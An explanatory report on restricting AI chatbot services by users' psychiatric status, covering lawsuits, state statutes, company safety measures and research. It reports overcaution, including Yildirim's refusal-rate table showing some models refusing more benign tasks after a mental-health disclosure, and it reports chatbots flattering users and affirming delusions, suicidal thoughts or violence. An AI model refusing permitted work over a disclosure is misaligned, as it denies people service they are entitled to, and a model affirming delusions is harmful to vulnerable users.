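# Restricting AI services by psychiatric status: legal and ethical limits

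## What a restriction can turn on: diagnosis, record, symptoms or conduct

Restricting an AI service by psychiatric status means refusing people all or part of it because they have, have had or seem to have a mental disorder. Most of these services are chatbots, programs that use large language models to reply to what users type. People use chatbots for work and homework, and many also use them for company. Restriction became widely debated when journalists and psychiatrists began describing users who had lost touch with reality over weeks of chatting. Some clinicians now want companies to screen users for mental illness, and a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) faulted the companies for not screening or warning vulnerable patients.

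*Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (Hastings, 2025) defines psychosis as difficulty telling what is real from what is not. Its symptoms include hallucinations and delusions (fixed beliefs that survive contrary evidence). *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside intensive or prolonged chatbot use. This condition is not a recognised diagnosis, and researchers have not established that chatbots cause it. In the usual account, a person begins with ordinary use, and the chatbot then affirms one odd belief, followed by a slightly odder one. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm of this sort. They found markers of flattery and agreement in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages.

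A company that wants to protect such users could base its rule on a diagnosis, a record of treatment or commitment, present symptoms, a lack of decision-making capacity, or specified conduct. Each criterion covers a different group of people.

### Five grounds

A diagnosis is a clinician's judgment that a person's history and symptoms fit a category in a manual, usually the psychiatric manual DSM-5-TR in the United States. Making that judgment takes training, and the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2024) repeats the caution that people without clinical training must not apply the manual mechanically. Even a clinician should take a careful history as well as check off symptoms, according to *Use of the Manual* (2022), in the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR. A diagnosis also reveals little about a person's current condition. Bipolar disorder, for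 example, which causes episodes of mania and depression, stays on the chart through years without an episode.

A record documents a past event, such as a prescription, a hospital stay or a court order. Some records are much more serious than others. US federal gun law relies on one of the most serious, civil commitment, a formal order that places a person in psychiatric care against their will. *Revising Definitions of “Adjudicated as a Mental Defective”* (2026), from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which enforces that law, gives the current definition. A court, board, commission or other lawful authority must have made the commitment, and neither a stay for observation nor a voluntary admission counts. Commitments for drug use do count, according to the full text of the regulation in Giffords' *Mental Health Reporting in Connecticut*, so even a commitment record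 does not necessarily indicate psychosis.

Records also get used in ways their makers did not intend. Since 1997, ATF has treated veterans as barred from having guns if the Department of Veterans Affairs found them mentally incompetent. That finding concerns whether they can manage their benefits, and the department's regulation does not expressly require it to consider whether they are dangerous. In May 2026, ATF proposed ending the practice, calling its own definition overbroad.

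Present symptoms are what a person experiences or shows now. They can come before any diagnosis, and Hastings notes high-profile cases among people with no history of mental illness. They can also fade while the diagnosis remains. Many never appear in a chat. For example, the warning signs in the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* include pulling away from other people and falling behind on school, work or chores.

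Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The law presumes that everyone has capacity until someone shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities. An unwise choice does not by itself show a lack of capacity, and neither does a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, does not by itself prove that someone cannot make a decision.

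Treating a diagnosis, a detention record or symptoms as proof of incapacity is also bad psychiatry. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, assessed 84 symptomatic in-patients with schizophrenia and related psychoses in south London, three quarters of them formally detained. Of these patients, 51% had the capacity to decide whether to join a biobank, which stores blood or saliva samples for research, and 31% had the capacity to decide about their own admission and treatment. Eighteen could make only the research decision, and three only the treatment decision. Disorganised thinking was most strongly associated with incapacity for the research decision, and lack of insight into one's illness with incapacity for the treatment decision. Hallucinations were linked to neither.

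Broader groups of patients tend to do better. One review of 37 studies, summarised in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, found that a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had capacity for treatment decisions. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* found that more than 70% of outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder understood their treatment options, and that a heavy burden of symptoms could temporarily compromise capacity. None of these figures concerns the decision to use a chatbot. That decision depends on different information, so a finding about a patient's capacity to decide on medication would not settle whether they can decide to use a chatbot.

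Finally, a restriction can depend on conduct, meaning acts or statements that the rule names in advance, such as threatening to kill someone. The rule applies regardless of the person's reasons.

Five invented users show how far the grounds come apart.

| User | Diagnosis | Treatment or commitment record | Present symptoms | Lacks capacity to choose the service | Specified conduct (a threat, a delusional claim) |
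|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher with bipolar disorder, well on medication for six years | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A student in a first psychotic episode who has never seen a doctor | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A hospital patient detained with schizophrenia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A man with no disorder who tells the chatbot he will attack his former partner | No | No | No | No | Yes |
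| A novelist with no disorder, writing in the voice of a paranoid narrator | No | No | No | No | Only on a careless reading |

The teacher meets only the two grounds that are easiest to put on a form, and the student, who is probably the person the company most wants to protect, meets neither of them.

A rule that uses a diagnosis or a treatment record is status-based because it restricts people for their psychiatric status, whatever they do. A rule that restricts anyone who makes a threat is conduct-based, since it applies regardless of psychiatric status. A rule about symptoms can be either, depending on its wording. Restricting "anyone who appears to be psychotic" is status-based because it depends on a conclusion about the person's mind. Restricting "anyone who tells the chatbot that aircraft are stealing their thoughts" is based on what people say, even though a psychiatrist might consider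 the statement a symptom. Capacity doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the English test requires an impairment of the mind or brain, which is a matter of status, but the impairment counts only if it makes the person unable to make the specific decision at the time.

### Five measures

The company separately chooses what to do about the people its rule picks out. It can refuse them an account, which denies them the whole service, or withhold one feature and leave the rest. Character.AI, which runs role-playing chatbots, took the second approach, based on age, when it announced the end of open-ended role-play for users under 18.

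A company can also change its model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and to point people in distress towards care. OpenAI also moved sensitive conversations to safer models. Changes like these don't require sorting users. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming to be sentient and stop professing love or friendship to anyone, which a company selling companionship would find hard to accept.

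Pausing a chat temporarily stops the user from continuing it. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions are similar but much milder, since the user can ignore them.

The remaining measure is to alert a third person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version that adults opt into by naming a friend, relative or caregiver. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, regardless of the user's psychiatric status. If it detects any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the situation. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice without any of the conversation.

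How much harm a mistake does depends on the restriction. A novelist who gets a few over-careful replies by mistake loses very little. If the company shuts her account, she loses her drafts, and if it writes to her brother about her mental state, it cannot undo the disclosure. England's Mental Capacity Act requires anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity to consider first whether a less restrictive course would serve the purpose as well. The Act does not govern a chatbot company's product rules, but it is sensible to ask the same question about each rule.

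### An invented service and its three rules

Suppose 10 million people a week use a company's companion chatbot, which maintains a steady personality and a relationship with each user. Its main attraction is long-memory role-play, in which the chatbot stays in character and remembers, across conversations, the story and everything the user has confided. The company wants to keep this feature from people at risk of psychosis.

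The worry has some basis. One participant studied by Moore and colleagues began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Others devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot's memory between sessions. The group at risk is small, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate the companion service would have about 7,000 such users in a week, but people who seek out an artificial companion may differ from ChatGPT's users as a whole.

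The company drafts three rules.

Under Rule A, the provider asks about diagnoses at sign-up and withholds the feature from anyone who reports a disorder that can involve psychosis. This rule is plainly status-based. It excludes the teacher if she answers honestly and admits the student, who has nothing to report.

Rule B replaces the question with software that reads users' messages and infers who probably has a disorder, and those people lose the feature. This rule might identify the student. It is still status-based, because a user's messages matter only as evidence of a disorder, and the software makes that inference without a clinician or a clinical history. The teacher may also lose the feature if she mentions her lithium.

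Rule C pauses the feature for anyone whose current chat shows signs, from a list the company publishes, of a developing delusion or a threat. The rest of the service stays open during the pause. Because Rule C is based on conduct, it pauses the feature for the man who threatens his former partner and does not restrict the teacher. Rule A would admit the man, and Rule B would give no reason to flag him.

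The company could start choosing its signs from an inventory, published by Moore and colleagues, of 28 kinds of message that recur in harmful conversations. Eighteen of them describe what the chatbot wrote, which suggests that part of the remedy is changing the product. Some of the ten that describe the user would be useless here, because users of a companion service routinely express affection for the chatbot and treat it as a person, as the company intended. Another is a user's statement that they have a mental disorder, and including it would turn Rule C into Rule A. This leaves a short list, chiefly expressions of delusional belief and of violent thoughts towards others.

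Even the short list has to be applied carefully. The same researchers do not suggest that their inventory can separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones. Because their software produces false positives, they recommend it only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review. They had to revise it many times to make it distinguish role-play from sincere statements. A role-play service would need the software mainly to make that distinction, which would determine whether the novelist is restricted.

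A delusion can also build too slowly for the researchers' software to detect, because it judged each message alongside only the three before it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole indicates a slide into psychosis. Its experiment ran fifteen models through the same 30-message script, in which a simulated user moves gradually from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Applying Rule C would therefore require reading the whole chat. Even then, it could miss a belief that grows over two months of short conversations, because it covers only the current chat.

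Rule C will probably affect mostly people with psychosis, because its list consists of delusional statements. The more closely that list tracks a set of diagnostic criteria, the stronger the objection that Rule C is effectively the same as Rule B. The rules still differ in two ways. Rule C treats the same words alike whoever writes them, so a user with schizophrenia who says nothing on the list keeps the feature. It also leaves no lasting judgment on the person, because the pause ends, whereas a user whom Rule B has marked as probably ill stays marked until someone revises the inference.

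### Government bans and private refusals

All three rules belong to a private company, and the law treats a company's refusal differently from a government's ban. The Gun Control Act of 1968 bans people with a qualifying commitment or adjudication from possessing a firearm and forbids anyone to knowingly sell them one, so a person it covers cannot legally buy one from another shop. Because the government imposes this ban, that person can challenge it under the US Constitution, for instance as a violation of the right to bear arms or of due process. The Constitution, with narrow exceptions, does not bind private businesses. A user turned away by the companion service must rely on statutes that regulate businesses, above all disability discrimination and privacy law, and on the contract with the company. That user is, however, free to sign up with a competitor. If a state legislature required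 every companion service to adopt Rule A, the company would still be the one refusing users, but they could challenge the law on constitutional grounds. The distinction between public and private is less sharp elsewhere. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers both public bodies and private service providers, and European human rights law, which binds states, sometimes obliges them to protect people from private parties.

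## Why AI services restrict distressed users, and how they do it now

A company loses a customer when it turns away a distressed user, and for years companies had little reason to do so. Lawsuits have now given them a reason, and state attorneys general, new statutes and some psychiatrists have added to the pressure. Most of that pressure is about how chatbots behave, with much less about who may use them.

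### The lawsuits

The first case to make significant progress was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought against the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims proceed for design defect (that the maker built its product in an unreasonably dangerous way) and for failure to warn users of a danger. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court left open whether a chatbot counts as a "product", and the parties settled before it reached the merits.

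Plaintiffs sue over design partly because of Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. They argue that a chatbot's human-like manner, persistent memory and techniques for keeping people talking are the company's own work, so the statute doesn't protect them. The invented companion service has all three features, and a plaintiff would probably challenge its long-memory role-play first.

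Most of the current suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge signed an order coordinating cases from several California counties. The San Francisco Superior Court now handles them together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve cases in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves.

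One pair of lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes both cases. Adams's executor sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state proceedings. The judge refused in April 2026 because the state cases would not resolve every claim, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether OpenAI is liable. That question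 was still open on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, but the woman's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The woman relied on both the alleged stalking and the man's stay in the facility. A cautious compliance department could easily treat the stay alone as enough reason to block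 someone, but the order does not require such a status-based rule.

Screening might have prevented some of these cases but not others, because the plaintiffs' histories vary. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of them, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health issues. He died by suicide after three months in which, his lawyers say, ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations about suffering. The group also represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversation brought on psychosis. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder when he told ChatGPT about his delusions. Rule A, the companion service's question about diagnoses at sign-up, would have kept him from the feature if he had answered truthfully, but it would have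 let Habib through. These are allegations, and plaintiffs' lawyers have an incentive to present their clients as healthy before they were harmed, so the share of plaintiffs with no earlier disorder may be smaller than the complaints suggest.

The complaints mostly fault the product. The man with bipolar disorder blames a lack of safeguards for what the chatbot told him, and the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. A company could address either complaint by changing how its chatbot responds to everyone.

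Litigation can even discourage screening. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A company that had screened every user with a questionnaire, or run Rule B's software over every message, would find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Its lawyers might then advise it to refuse everyone the screen flags, or to stop screening.

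### State enforcement

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight October complaints.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Their examples of harm include encouraging paranoia and delusions, failing to discourage suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say the chatbot makes users dependent by flattering them and imitating human emotion. Their other major accusation is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children.

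A company can answer the deception charge by describing the risks honestly to everyone, without sorting users. To answer the charge about children's data, it has to sort users by age. Neither charge gives the companion service a reason to ask about a mental disorder.

### What the chatbot statutes require

Five states passed statutes in 2025 that bear on distressed users, and each attaches its duties to something different.

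| Statute, as enacted | What triggers the duty | What the provider must or must not do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operating a companion chatbot; a user's expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; knowing that a user is a minor | Maintain a protocol against producing suicide or self-harm content, refer the user to a crisis service, and remind minors to take breaks |
| New York, General Business Law article 47 | Operating an AI companion; a user's expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions, refer the user to a crisis service, and remind users that they are not talking to a human |
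| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Offering therapy | Provide therapy only through a licensed professional, who may not leave therapeutic conversation to AI |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Offering or advertising AI as mental health care | Neither claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care nor supply one programmed to do so |
| Utah, HB 452 | Supplying a chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a therapist | Disclose that it is AI, and observe limits on advertising and on the use of what people tell it |

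None of the five laws, as enacted, requires or authorizes a provider to ask about a diagnosis or to refuse anyone who has one, so whether a provider may do so depends on disability law.

California's law comes nearest to supplying an argument for excluding suicidal people, though the argument fits the text badly. The law forbids a companion chatbot to engage with users unless its operator has the protocol, and a cautious lawyer might propose exclusion as the simplest way to comply. But the protocol governs what the chatbot produces and must include a referral for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and a user who is locked out never gets that referral. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. This requirement applies to the annual reports they must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and does not call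 for questionnaires at sign-up. The reports may not identify users.

New York's trigger is the clearest example of a conduct-based duty. A user triggers the referral by mentioning self-harm, whatever their psychiatric history.

Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy for everyone, so the teacher with bipolar disorder and her healthy colleague face the same legal limits. In practice, people who want therapy lose more, and many of them have a disorder. The Illinois act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. The ban would not cover the companion service, which does not offer therapy, but lawmakers who stopped therapists from using this kind of software seem unlikely to approve of a role-play company using it to decide who is ill.

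### Should companies screen people before use?

Some clinicians want AI companies to screen users for mental health problems before the first conversation. A letter in the Guardian in April 2026 proposed questionnaires about depression and suicide. An earlier Psychiatric Times report called chatbots contraindicated for suicidal patients, meaning unsafe because of their condition.

They have a serious case. Most other safeguards start working after a user has typed something alarming, and by then the user may have spent weeks with a chatbot that agrees with everything. Human reviewers may not make up the delay. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group, working through millions of messages, that cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A questionnaire at sign-up costs very little. It also asks how people feel now, so unlike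 Rule A it can reach someone who has never seen a doctor. (It would still probably miss the student in a first psychotic episode, since questions about low mood and suicide are not designed to find delusions.)

Even an accurate questionnaire leaves the company to decide what to do with the answer. In a clinic, a worrying score leads to a conversation with a professional. If the companion service uses the score to refuse an account, nobody talks to the applicant. The medical comparison has the same weakness. A doctor who rules out one drug has examined the patient and can usually offer another. The company has not examined the applicant and offers no substitute, so an applicant who cannot afford a therapist may be left alone with the problem.

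Critics of heavier liability also argue that it gives companies an incentive to avoid distressed users. A company can be held liable when a conversation with a suicidal user goes badly but receives no payment for one that goes well. If courts and legislatures increase that liability, the cheapest response is to end the conversation early, recite a helpline number or refuse the user. People who were benefiting from the service then get less from it, and lawsuits don't account for that loss.

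Some evidence suggests that distressed users could lose a useful source of support if AI services refused them. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health support, improved users' depression. It also cites research suggesting that people may tell a chatbot about symptoms they would hide from a therapist, because they expect less judgment. If services refused people who disclosed symptoms, users would learn to hide their symptoms from chatbots too. However, Therabot's results don't automatically apply to companion chatbots that play fictional characters.

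The incentive argument also leaves out a company's option to fix the chatbot instead of withdrawing. A company facing a design claim can make the chatbot stop endorsing delusions, which helps everyone who uses it. The effect of liability therefore depends on what courts treat as the fault. If they fault a chatbot for telling a frightened man that his mother is spying on him, companies will work on the chatbot, whereas a ruling that the company should never have let him use it would push them towards excluding users. So far, plaintiffs have mostly argued the first theory.

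### What companies do now

OpenAI has published the fullest account of its process, in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The process deals with violence and has several stages.

OpenAI trains its model to refuse requests that could help someone carry out violence, while still discussing violence in history, news or fiction. Separately, automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of a policy violation. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of banned terms. When they flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or find a violation.

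When a violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a date, because a dangerous user may never type them.

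OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 October the company announced further measures, to begin within weeks. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats with the same user for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking.

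This plan is close to the companion service's Rule C. The plan's weak point is the word "fixating", which describes a state of mind. A user who asks about poison forty times may be fixated or may be writing a crime novel. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have unwanted, horrifying thoughts of hurting someone they love, and may return to the subject repeatedly because the thoughts distress them. A rule about repeated violent talk could often catch them even though it never mentions their disorder. The company could reduce that risk by publishing what counts as a sign, as Rule C does.

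The measures for distress are gentler. ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the worst cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The company shares only what the parent needs to help.

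OpenAI openly sorts users by age. Its software estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18 and moves those it thinks are into a teen version. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* promises stronger safeguards in that version around self-harm and around dangerous, romantic or sexual role-play. Rule B would sort users in much the same way, by inferring a personal characteristic from how they write, but its mistakes would be harder to correct. An adult whom the software takes for a teenager can prove their age through a verification company. A user wrongly identified as psychotic under Rule B has no equivalent proof, and insisting that they are not ill may only make the reviewer think they have less insight into their condition.

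Other companies have published similar measures. In 2025 Anthropic added a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner pointing to human help. It also gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI, by contrast, ends chats because of danger to others. Continuing a chat might feed an obsession, while ending it suddenly might cut the user off from the only source suggesting help. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app concern what the chatbot may produce and rule out instructions for self-harm. Meta said in January 2026 that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready, a restriction by age like Character.AI's.

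| Measure | What sets it off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban for planning violence | Messages that reviewers judge to break the rules | Conduct |
| OpenAI's referral to police | Conversations showing imminent, credible risk to others | Conduct |
| OpenAI's ending of chats and pausing of accounts | Signs of fixation on violence | Conduct, with a judgment about the user's mind built in |
| Crisis resources (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Expressions of distress or suicidal thoughts | Conduct |
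| OpenAI's notice to a parent | Signs of acute distress in a linked teen account | Present symptoms, together with age |
| Teen restrictions (OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta) | Known or estimated age | Status, but age and not psychiatric status |
| Anthropic's ending of chats | Persistent abuse | Conduct |

None of these measures depends on a diagnosis. The parental notice comes closest to being based on psychiatric status, and it alerts a parent without reducing the teenager's access to the service.

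### What models do when a user discloses a condition

A company can have no status-based rule and still treat people differently, because a language model may react to a disclosure in ways that nobody chose. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The March 2026 experiment used AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 malicious tasks, each with a benign counterpart.

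Each agent received every task in three versions. In the first, the user gave no information about themselves. The second opened with a short biography of a project coordinator on a small team who reads, watches films and occasionally travels. The third added one sentence to that biography: "I have a mental health condition." Everything else was identical, so any difference between the second and third versions came from that sentence or from chance. A language model judged whether the agent had refused at any point. These are the refusal rates on the benign tasks.

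| Model | No biography | Generic biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

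In the top row, Opus 4.5 refused nearly half of the harmless tasks from a user who mentioned a mental health condition. The generic biography, which gave the user's hobbies and job, raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and the disclosure added another 8. Yildirim ran the comparison for eight models, which raises the odds of a chance finding. After correction for this, the disclosure's extra effect on refusals of harmless tasks was not statistically reliable for any model. The total increase from no biography to the full disclosure was reliable only for Opus and Haiku.

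So the experiment gives reason to suspect that one or two of these models refuse people because of psychiatric status, but it does not establish it, and 176 tasks may have been too few to do so. In a smaller test with three models, Yildirim replaced the sentence with one about a physical disability or a chronic illness, and the pattern did not consistently recur, which suggests that mental health wording matters in particular. Yildirim does not attribute the effect to stigma. The model might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful, or certain words might trigger a safety filter. Absolute refusal rates would also probably be lower for ordinary requests, because the benign tasks in this benchmark are counterparts of malicious ones. The models are now a year old, and a company using a newer one would need to repeat the test. That would take little work, since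 it only involves running the same tasks with and without the sentence and comparing the results.

If the companion service found such a gap, it would have a status-based restriction that appears in none of its rules. Its long memory would make the problem worse, because a condition the teacher mentioned once could affect its response to every later request.

An AI service can respond to a disclosure by refusing or by referring the person to human help. Benson and colleagues measured referrals in a study published in November 2026. They took 42 symptoms from two standard questionnaires, the Beck inventories for depression and anxiety, and wrote a statement for each at four levels of severity, from no symptom to severe. With five phrasings of each statement, this made 840 prompts. They gave these to GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and six fairly small, openly downloadable models, and counted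 how often the reply recommended a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline.

All eight models referred people much more often when they disclosed any symptom, even a mild one such as "I've been tossing and turning in bed". The models differed in how they responded to more severe symptoms, and many did not refer significantly more as a symptom went from mild to moderate or severe. They also sometimes referred people who had disclosed no symptoms, and all eight did so in response to "My energy levels have not changed much". Half of the models often gave helpline details, and the other half rarely did. When the prompts implied suicidal thoughts, nearly every reply contained a referral of some kind.

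Too many referrals do less harm than a refusal, since the user can ignore them, but a model that responds the same way to a bad night and to severe depression gives a company little basis for deciding whom to restrict. Worse, a reviewer trained in psychology found that the models suggested a mental health condition to the user in 23.5% of the replies checked, ranging from 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% for Google's Gemma 3. If a service saved those suggestions in its memory of the user, it would be building the kind of record Rule B depends on, even if no one had decided to.

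In a further test, the most relevant one for role-play services, the researchers copied descriptions of popular Character.AI characters and told the models to stay in role. Referrals fell significantly for all eight models, by more than half for most, and they fell even for the most severe disclosures. Breaking character to recommend a doctor spoils the story, and the model cannot easily tell whether the user is sad or playing a sad character. California and New York nonetheless require a companion service to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and neither statute makes an exception for a chatbot that is in character. The company would do better to run its detection in separate software that reads the conversation but takes no part in it.

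## Whether psychiatric status predicts harm, and how often a screen is wrong

Rules A and B, the companion service's two status-based rules, make sense only if people with a psychiatric history are more likely to come to harm with a chatbot, and if the company can find them among its 10 million weekly users. Some evidence suggests that they are at greater risk, but it is limited. The difficulty in finding them is mostly arithmetic and would remain even with very good screening software.

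### Does a psychiatric history raise the risk?

A direct test would follow chatbot users with and without a psychiatric history and compare how many in each group came to harm. The main studies of 2026 instead tested chatbots, searched hospital records or surveyed users at one point in time.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, covering delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with an ordinary statement of similar length and structure, and in August 2025 they gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Blinded clinicians rated the replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for a psychotic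 statement as for an ordinary one. With GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users, they were nine times as high.

Headlines such as *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) use a lower figure for the free version, which comes from analysing all three versions together in the same data. Both 26 and 43 are odds ratios, so neither means that the free version gave that many times as many bad replies. The uncertainty range around the 43 is 18 to 113, so the effect is clearly large but its size is not well known.

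The experiment involved no patients. Anyone who typed those statements would have received similar replies, whatever their psychiatric history, and the teacher with bipolar disorder, asking for help with a lesson plan, would not have typed them. The result therefore supports a rule about psychotic content, or a better chatbot, more than a rule about diagnoses. It also dates from 2025, and Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had issued at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared.

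Single statements may also understate the problem, because delusions tend to build up over long conversations. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models at three points in an escalating conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. The longest version ran to 116 turns, according to 404 Media, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest. The newer GPT-5.2 was more likely to challenge the delusion. A user's risk depends a good deal on which model answers, which the company directly controls.

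Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and that the researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases involved worsened delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

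Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, concludes in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He has good reason to believe the 38 cases are a small fraction of the total, because doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots. But everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so it cannot show that illness raises the risk.

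The study allows a rough estimate of how many patients a status-based rule would restrict for each one it protected. The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total. If staff recorded only one case in twenty, the true number would be 760, or 1.4%, and a rule excluding every patient would restrict about 70 people for each one harmed. The ratio would be lower if it counted only patients who use chatbots, but that number cannot be determined from the notes.

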